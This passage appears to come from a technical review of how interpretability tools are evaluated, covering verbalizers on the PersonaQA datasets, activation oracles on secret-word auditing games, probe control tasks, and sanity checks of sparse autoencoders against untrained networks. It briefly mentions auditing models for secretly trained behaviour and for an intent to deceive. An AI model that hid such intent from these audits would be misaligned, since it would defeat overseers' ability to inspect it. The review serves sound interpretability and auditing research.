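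The equations also cannot show whether the judge uses the words in the other tasks to select answers or to derive them. Brauer and colleagues tested this on two-fact addition by replacing both correct numbers in each list with random ones and leaving the words unchanged. Sonnet's score fell from 82.3% to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0% to 28.2% for Kimi K2. They conclude that the judge chooses among candidates in the list rather than generating them.

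The fall in score shows that the numbers matter, but not that the judge depends on them entirely. Without the right numbers, a judge that could only choose from the list would almost never name both. Sonnet still did so in 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's examples, nearly half its normal score, so it must have worked many of them out from element names or from numbers written as words. It might have named both more often if the random replacements hadn't misled it. Some unknown part of the judge's gain on the element tasks may therefore come from its own knowledge of chemistry, just as some of its gain on the city task may come from its own knowledge of geography. The equations are the only task without this problem, and the judge contributes nothing on them.

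### People who do not exist

The equations protect against outside knowledge only because the judge never sees the prompt. A verbalizer that reconstructed the equations from the activations could solve them itself. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the answers in the subject model's weights instead of its input.

The PersonaQA dataset describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained the subject model on all 36,000 texts. In the test, the subject model reads only "My name is" followed by the person's name. The verbalizer must then complete a phrase like "The country of origin for".

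There are three versions of the dataset:

- In the original, the attributes fit stereotypes about the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but redistributes the attributes, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and attributes are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

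Unlike the shuffled control, this shuffling changes the facts that the subject model learns.

The table shows accuracy for the first two versions. Both models start from Llama 3.1 8B. The text-only baseline receives the name but no activations. On PersonaQA-Fantasy, every method scored 0.00 on every attribute.

| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
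| Original | Text-only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original | LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text-only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

On the original version, LIT names the right country twice as often as the text-only baseline. LIT's accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.03 when the countries no longer fit the names, and to 0.00 when the countries are invented, so its lead over the baseline is not good evidence of privileged information.

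This mistake is even easier to make with Ministral 8B in both roles. LIT scores 1.00 on the original countries and the text-only baseline scores 0.03, but LIT falls to 0.01 after shuffling. The baseline did badly mostly because it refused to answer or filled its 20 tokens with conversation. A verbalizer can therefore beat a text-only baseline by a wide margin without reading anything beyond a name.

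Li and colleagues also scored the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled subject model against the original attributes, which that model had never learned. LIT's accuracy on countries against these original attributes was 0.94. For example, when the subject model had been trained to place Mohammad Aziz in France, LIT would typically still answer "Pakistan".

The subject model may never have properly learned the shuffled facts, since they conflict with what it knew about names. The paper's recall tests are for the fantasy version, where the subject model completed sentences about the people's attributes with an accuracy between 0.50 for board games and 0.92 for music, while an untrained copy scored zero. But even if the subject model didn't learn the shuffled facts, a faithful verbalizer should not have been so confident about the stereotypes unless the subject model was itself representing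 them. The name alone might well lead a Llama model to represent Pakistan, so the 0.94 doesn't prove that the association came from the verbalizer's weights.

### Why Patchscopes still scores after the shuffle

After shuffling, Patchscopes scores 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, well above the other methods. These scores are less impressive given that only a few sports and board games are popular, so a plausible guess has a reasonable chance of being right. Patchscopes also gets an attempt at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers, and one correct attempt is enough for the answer to count as correct. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.9% per attempt would produce a score of 0.24, and 1.0% would produce 0.27.

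To test this explanation, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama model each question 32 times without activations, again counting a question as a success if any answer was correct. The model scored 0.19 on both sports and games, five to eight points below Patchscopes. The researchers attribute this gap to the ordinary model's wordier answers. On food and drink, which have many more possible answers, the model scored zero and Patchscopes scored 0.00 and 0.01.

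Another of their results explains that remaining lead better. They ran Patchscopes on the subject model that had learned the original attributes and scored its answers against the shuffled ones. It got 0.22 on sports and 0.27 on games. It scored almost exactly the same on the subject model that had learned the shuffled attributes, so learning them made practically no difference. The names, method, number of attempts and answer length stay the same in this comparison, and only which attributes the subject model had learned changes. That makes it a better control than the 32 repeated guesses, which come from a different prompt and a wordier model.

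### How to interpret the zeros on the fantasy version

The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy are in one respect the least informative result, even though they look the most decisive, because a verbalizer that has never come across the word "Zephyrball" would have to spell it out from the activations. It might detect that the subject model associates Gravos Brixuna with some fast ball game and still be unable to name it. On the shuffled version, the right answers are words the verbalizer knows, such as "France" and "skiing", so the low scores there are stronger evidence that it isn't reading the facts.

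The facts may also be missing from the activations. A model can store someone's favourite drink in its weights without retrieving it every time it reads that person's name. The recall test shows that the subject model could retrieve the fact when prompted for it, but the verbalizer received activations from a sentence that didn't require the fact, "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

One clear advantage of the fantasy version is that guessing is practically impossible, but scoring errors can still produce a hit. Patchscopes had a tiny non-zero score with Ministral, and the researchers inspected it and found that the "correct answer" was part of a longer word.

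### A verbalizer that knows more than the subject model

If verbalizers draw on their own knowledge, teaching them about the invented world should affect their answers. To test this, Li and colleagues built a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people but at most ten possible answers per attribute, and ran two tests. In the first, the subject model had learned about all 200 people, while the verbalizer had learned about only some of them and had to answer questions about others. In the second, the subject model was an ordinary Llama model with no knowledge of the invented world, and the verbalizer received its activations for people the verbalizer had learned about. A faithful verbalizer should score zero in the second test, since the subject model never learned those facts.

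| Attribute | LIT, subject model knows the facts | LIT, subject model doesn't | Patchscopes, subject model knows the facts | Patchscopes, subject model doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
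| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The scores in the second test are well above zero. A Llama model that was never exposed to braiseroast can't represent it as someone's favourite food, so the verbalizer must be supplying these words itself.

It is less clear whether the verbalizer has memorized facts about the individual people or just guesses from the vocabulary of the invented world. With ten equally common answers, a random guess is right 10% of the time. Guessing can do better if there are fewer answers or if some are more common than others. LIT's 0.12 on countries is about what guessing would give. Its scores between 0.23 and 0.28 on drinks, music, sports and games are above 10%, but always giving the same answer would match them if about a quarter of the people shared that answer. Only the 0.45 on food would need a very uneven distribution of answers to be explained by guessing.

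Patchscopes results are even harder to interpret. If the method named one of ten answers at random at each of the 32 layers, it would be right at least once 97% of the time. A success rate of about 2% per layer would be enough to produce its highest score, 0.50, and it could reach that rate by naming a random item from the right category at one layer in five.

Comparing the two tests also suggests that the verbalizer was guessing. In the first, the verbalizer hadn't learned about the people and could only have got their attributes from the subject model. In the second, only the verbalizer had learned about them. If it relied heavily on its memory of individual people, it should do much better in the second test, and if it read the subject model's facts well, it should do much better in the first. The averages are nearly the same, as one would expect if it had mostly learned which words are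 possible answers. This comparison is imperfect because the tests used different sets of people. Giving the verbalizer the activations for one name and scoring its answers against another person's attributes would measure the guessing rate directly.

Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may need training on the same data as the subject model, and that its success then depends more on shared knowledge than on faithful reading. Their results support the warning about fabricated answers, but they don't establish that the activations contained facts the verbalizers failed to read. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute directly from an activation, averaged only 0.25 on new people in the larger dataset, about the same as LIT. The subject model recalled only 20% of the countries, although it recalled 78% or more of every other attribute. The probe may have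 missed information in the activations, because it had just 160 people to learn from and each activation had 4,096 numbers. Still, a test of faithful reading is much more convincing when another method has already found the information there.

### Secrets that activation oracles can report

Activation oracles are the best evidence that a verbalizer can report information that only the subject model contains. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) concludes that oracles trained on diverse tasks match or exceed the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks, which involve knowledge or behaviour that the subject model acquired through extra training. According to Anthropic, the oracles were best or tied for best on three of four tasks. The exception was a task on which ordinary prompting could elicit the secret from the subject model.

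The secret-word game is a good test because the oracle can't know the word from its own weights. The subject model learned the word through extra training, while the oracle was trained only on the original model's activations. The researchers take activations at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so the text up to that point doesn't reveal the word either, provided the earlier conversation contains no hints. An oracle might still guess a popular word, but using several subject models with different secrets would expose that. With these precautions, a high score can't easily come from text inversion or from the oracle's own knowledge.

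This appears to contradict the results from PersonaQA, but differences between the tests could explain it. A model playing the word game has one secret word and only has to give hints about it, so it is likely to represent that word as it begins its reply. The PersonaQA subject model has learned 432 facts about 72 people, and a prompt that only introduces a person by name doesn't call for any particular fact. The oracle only has to recognise a prominent concept, while LIT and Patchscopes have to find the attribute that belongs to a particular name.

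Narrow training can also leave a trace that doesn't depend on the input. The GPT-5 agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* could identify a model's extra training from activations on unrelated web text. A constant trace of the secret word would make the word easier for the oracle to find. An oracle that reports such a trace is still using the activations, but its success is weak evidence that it could find one fact among hundreds.

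The verbalizers also differ. Oracles have more varied training than LIT or Patchscopes, and Anthropic reports that they improve with both the amount and the variety of training data. Better training is therefore a plausible explanation for the different results, but the tests differ in other ways too, so it is uncertain how much training explains. Testing an oracle and LIT with the same subject models, activations, questions and scoring would isolate its effect.

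The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues show that two verbalization methods can give fluent answers about facts the subject model doesn't have, while the secret-word results show that a verbalizer with broader training can sometimes report a fact it doesn't have itself. The secret-word results don't rule out invented answers in other cases, and Anthropic warns that oracles may confabulate plausible guesses. A counterpart to the second test with the larger fantasy dataset could build an oracle from a model that had learned a secret word and apply it to a model that hadn't. If the oracle still named the word, its success on the original game would deserve less trust.

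### The cost of artificial tasks

Tasks like these have right answers that are easy to define, but they differ greatly from the questions an auditor wants to answer. The hidden value is a number, a word or a country, and the researchers know in advance that it exists. An auditor might want to know whether a model intends to deceive someone, and that intention may not correspond to any single token or have one correct description. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a discrete, nameable hidden value and a subject model that isn't trying to hide its reasoning. They suggest that a capable judge might infer a goal or an intention from related tokens, but their equations can't test that.

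A judge's main contribution is to interpret evidence using outside knowledge, and the better a task excludes that knowledge, the less it tests this contribution. Recognising a bias towards risky investing from the words "stocks", "investments" and "high", for example, requires some knowledge of finance. On the equations, where outside knowledge is useless, the judge is no better than direct match. A good result there validates the evidence list but doesn't show that the judge interprets more open-ended lists correctly. Researchers who dismissed every inference a judge makes from its own knowledge would also lose most of the reason for using one.

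A better compromise is to use tasks where outside knowledge helps with interpretation but leads to the wrong answer. PersonaQA-Shuffled does this by assigning real countries to the wrong people. Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the subject model and the verbalizer answer differently given the same input, then checking whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the subject model's activations. These differences can arise naturally, for example when one model's training data ends later than the other's, so the test wouldn't require an invented world.

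The addition task could work in a similar way. The prompt might assign new numbers to the elements, stating that boron counts as 41. If the judge sees "boron" and "41" in the list and answers 41, it has used the word "boron" to choose a number that the subject model represented. If it answers 5, it has relied on its own knowledge of boron's atomic number.

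## Tests with random labels and untrained networks

An older type of control keeps a test's inputs, possible answers and scoring, but removes whatever the subject model could have learned about the task. Researchers either give the inputs random labels or replace the trained network with an untrained one. Any score that remains must come from something other than what the model learned about the task.

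### Random labels for words

Random labels were first used to check probes, which are simple classifiers of activations. A probe trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences may learn the task itself. Its accuracy is then weak evidence that the subject model represents what the labels describe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk for part-of-speech tagging, which uses 45 labels such as noun and verb. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears.

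Take the sentence "The dog barked at the cat". The real labels are determiner, noun, verb, preposition, determiner, noun. A random draw might make "the" a verb, "dog" a preposition, "barked" and "at" nouns, and "cat" a determiner. If a probe gets all six real labels right and four of the six random ones, then

selectivity = real-task accuracy − control-task accuracy = 100% − 67% = 33 points

Nothing about English connects "dog" with "preposition", so the probe must have recognised the word from its activation and memorised the label during training. For a word absent from the training data, such as "ferret", the probe could only guess the random label, though it might still identify the word as a noun from context.

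The table gives results for ELMo. The larger probes have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless stated.

| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
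| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real labels, but it also memorises random labels far better. Its small advantage may therefore come from its own capacity. Reducing it to 10 units barely lowers its score on real labels but lowers its score on random labels by 12 points.

The last row comes from a randomly initialised network running on ELMo's trained word vectors. Its accuracy is within 0.3 points of that of ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone can understate what training that layer achieved, because most words each have one usual part of speech, and a probe that can identify the word can usually predict the right label. The second layer's selectivity is almost 11 points higher, because words are harder to identify from it.

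Selectivity depends on the probe's size and training, which researchers have to tune. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes to avoid this tuning by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure accounts for the effort of learning. Conditional usable information is another way to discount memorised words.

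Researchers still use random labels, now often designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so they detect more than position.

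Shuffling labels across examples can also show how accurate a trained probe can be using only the task-level prior. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, 24% and 18% on three tasks, almost exactly what knowing the position alone would give. With the real labels, probes scored between 94% and 100%.

### What random labels can say about a judge

A judge with a fixed prompt has no training labels to memorise. If researchers secretly assigned boron the number 41 and scored the judge against random labels like that, it would almost never be right. Its selectivity would therefore be nearly as high as its real accuracy, even if it had got every real answer by converting element names to atomic numbers from memory, such as "boron" to 5. Random labels only detect what a reader learns from the labels, so high selectivity would not rule out that the judge relied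 on what it already knew.

The method transfers better to verbalizers such as activation oracles, because they train on questions with labelled answers. One could train a verbalizer on random answers about a set of names and measure how many it memorises. If it memorises many, its results on real answers for the same names may also reflect memorisation. A low score would not rule out that the verbalizer uses knowledge from its earlier training.

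*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which used a prompted language model as the probe, raises another problem with random-label tests. The probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe was the least prone to learning the task by itself. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should succeed whatever representations it receives. But each random label depends on the word, and a pretrained model's representations identify words very well, so the subject model's training can make even an arbitrary task easier.

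### Scoring descriptions of features

Untrained networks became an important control for another use of language models, describing *features*, the directions or units in the activations that researchers hope correspond to single concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a candidate feature that is active on only some tokens.

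An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand. *Automated interpretability* uses language models instead:

1. Researchers collect the passages on which a latent is most active.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads them and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements".
3. Another model, or another copy of the same one, receives the description and new passages, and predicts where the latent is active.

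The explainer is a kind of judge, but there is no known hidden value to check its description against, so researchers score the description by how well the second model, the predictor, performs when given it. In *simulation* scoring, the predictor estimates the latent's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activity. In *detection*, the predictor identifies which passages activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the predictor judges whether they fit the description.

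These scores remain a common measure of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 neurons and then, for each one, classify 20 passages, half of which activated the neuron. Accuracy was 0.866 for the new design and 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same validation loss, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is good evidence that the new model's neurons are easier to describe, but a neuron can be easy to describe even if it does nothing that required training.

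### Descriptions of an untrained transformer

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
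- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives every occurrence of every token a new random input vector.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents and made the predictions. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the noise control is near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions is wider at 70 million parameters. Detection scores and several measures of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations are also broadly similar for trained and randomised versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data did not change the pattern on the two models tested.

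One latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model shows how this is possible. It responds to the word "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The explainer described it partly as "nouns denoting people who train others", which fits only the tennis coaches. The description can still help a predictor find the right word in many passages.

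An untrained transformer can support such a latent because its activations still depend on the input. The word "trainers" starts from the same vector every time, and the residual stream carries that vector forward while the random layers add to it. The noise control gives "trainers" a different vector at each occurrence, so its latents no longer depend on the text and their descriptions predict almost nothing.

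Heap and colleagues also explain why an SAE can find separate features in random activations. Suppose a long list *z* of mostly inactive features produces a shorter vector *x* through a matrix *D*, with a little noise *e*. A random layer that multiplies by *W* then gives

*x* = *Dz* + *e*, so *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *We*

Multiplying by random weights changes the features' directions, but the same few features stay active. Random weights can therefore preserve this sparse structure if the word vectors already have it. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in the transformers.

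What did separate the trained models was how many different tokens activated each latent. If *q(t)* is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token *t*, its token entropy is

*H* = −Σ *q(t)* log₂ *q(t)*

A latent active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one active equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a good description score. They respond to varied words that one description covers, as one would expect of an abstract concept. High entropy alone isn't enough to indicate an abstract concept, since the noise control also had high entropy.

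Heap and colleagues claim that average scores can't establish that SAEs find something learned in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing learned. They tested only one family of models, and they acknowledge that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE might describe faithfully. In contrast, earlier work by Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The first result is consistent with the wider gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. To explain the second, they suggest that a useful chess concept may not be rare in the way that most words are, so it isn't directly available in the input.

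### Autoencoders with random parts

One can also keep the trained subject model and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent challenge of this kind. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstructed vector. The researchers fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

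The mild version had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.5 for chance. The table shows other measures for one SAE design at the model's twelfth layer.

| SAE | Variance explained | Classifying from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
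| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The second column of scores measures how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing swaps latent values between cities such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the subject model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. The causal editing score averages how well the swap makes the intended change and how well it preserves the other answers.

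The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. It is based on comparing the trained SAEs with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline matches them on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on classification and editing, and in all 30 on variance explained. With only three training runs per version, the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence of equality.

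The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5, the score of an edit that changed nothing. Such an edit would fail completely at the intended change but leave everything else intact. Measured this way, the random decoder's score of 0.554 is a gain of about 0.05, only a quarter of the trained SAE's gain. At Gemma's nineteenth layer, the trained SAE scores just 0.512, so the close agreement of the baselines there mostly shows that none of the edits worked.

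The mild version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The mild version's encoder can learn when each latent should be active, which is the only thing the description score tests. The random encoder is the fairer baseline for that score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

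On the other hand, raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 leaves much less freedom, and the editing score still fell only to 0.681. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. The researchers present these results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

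Some tests do separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched groups of SAE latents from image models to attributes that people had labelled, such as a striped belly on a bird. Because larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance, the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. Of the measures they compared, only the matching score and the image-pair test reliably passed their sanity checks.

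### Scores without the description

A predictor may also succeed because of how researchers build the test passages. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public database. In most active passages, the token that activated the feature most strongly was exactly in the centre. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the centre token is marked scored 0.979 in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and silent passages. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

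The first figure depends on a reconstruction, because the database doesn't store the marks. If the marks on silent passages were instead in random places, the centre rule would score 0.880. Another rule, based only on the number of marks, scored 0.969. It is uncertain whether the language models used either cue. In the 16 cases per model where the centre rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it.

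Chen found similar cues in current versions of the software family that Heap and colleagues used. These cues are unlikely to explain the overlap between trained and random transformers, because the noise control went through the same scoring. A predictor that relied on the cues should have scored well on that control too, but scores were near chance.

Chen also ran a version of the shuffled control, giving predictors the description of another feature. The test used simulation scoring on passages cut at random points, which removes the centre cue. The correlation fell from 0.194 to 0.019 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.331 to 0.013 for Jev, a commercial decision model, so both evidently used the descriptions. But a predictor could pass the same test on an untrained transformer, because a description of the "trainers" latent helps predict when it is active.

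### Learned computation and single answers

A score that is just as high on an untrained network isn't evidence of learned computation. A much higher score on the trained network shows that training made a difference, but not what that difference was. Suppose someone ran the addition task of Brauer and colleagues on a fully randomised DeepSeek V3. The logit lens would produce arbitrary tokens, and the judge would almost never name both atomic numbers. The judge's score would drop sharply whether it had previously copied "5" from the list or worked it out from "boron", because both tokens would be gone.

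A more informative test would keep the trained input and output matrices and randomise only the layers between them. Random attention might carry traces of the element names to the filler positions, where the logit lens might pick them up. If the judge then named the right numbers more often than chance, it would be converting names from the question into numbers itself, since no trained layer could have retrieved the numbers. A score of zero would prove little, because the traces might be too weak to detect.

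A judge's score on an untrained network is also a poor measure of guessing, and the blind baseline is a better one. Suppose a judge scores 70% on a yes/no test with evenly split answers when its evidence comes from an untrained network. Blind guessing would give 50%, and the other 20 points could come from information about the input words that remains in the activations. Treating the whole 70% as guesswork would overstate how much the judge guesses.

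Description scores differ even more from a judge's answer about one example. They average over many passages and usually over many latents, and the predictor is given a description rather than evidence from the example itself. A predictor told to look for people who train others may correctly pick out a passage about running shoes because it contains the word "trainers". This raises the latent's score even though the description is wrong about that passage.
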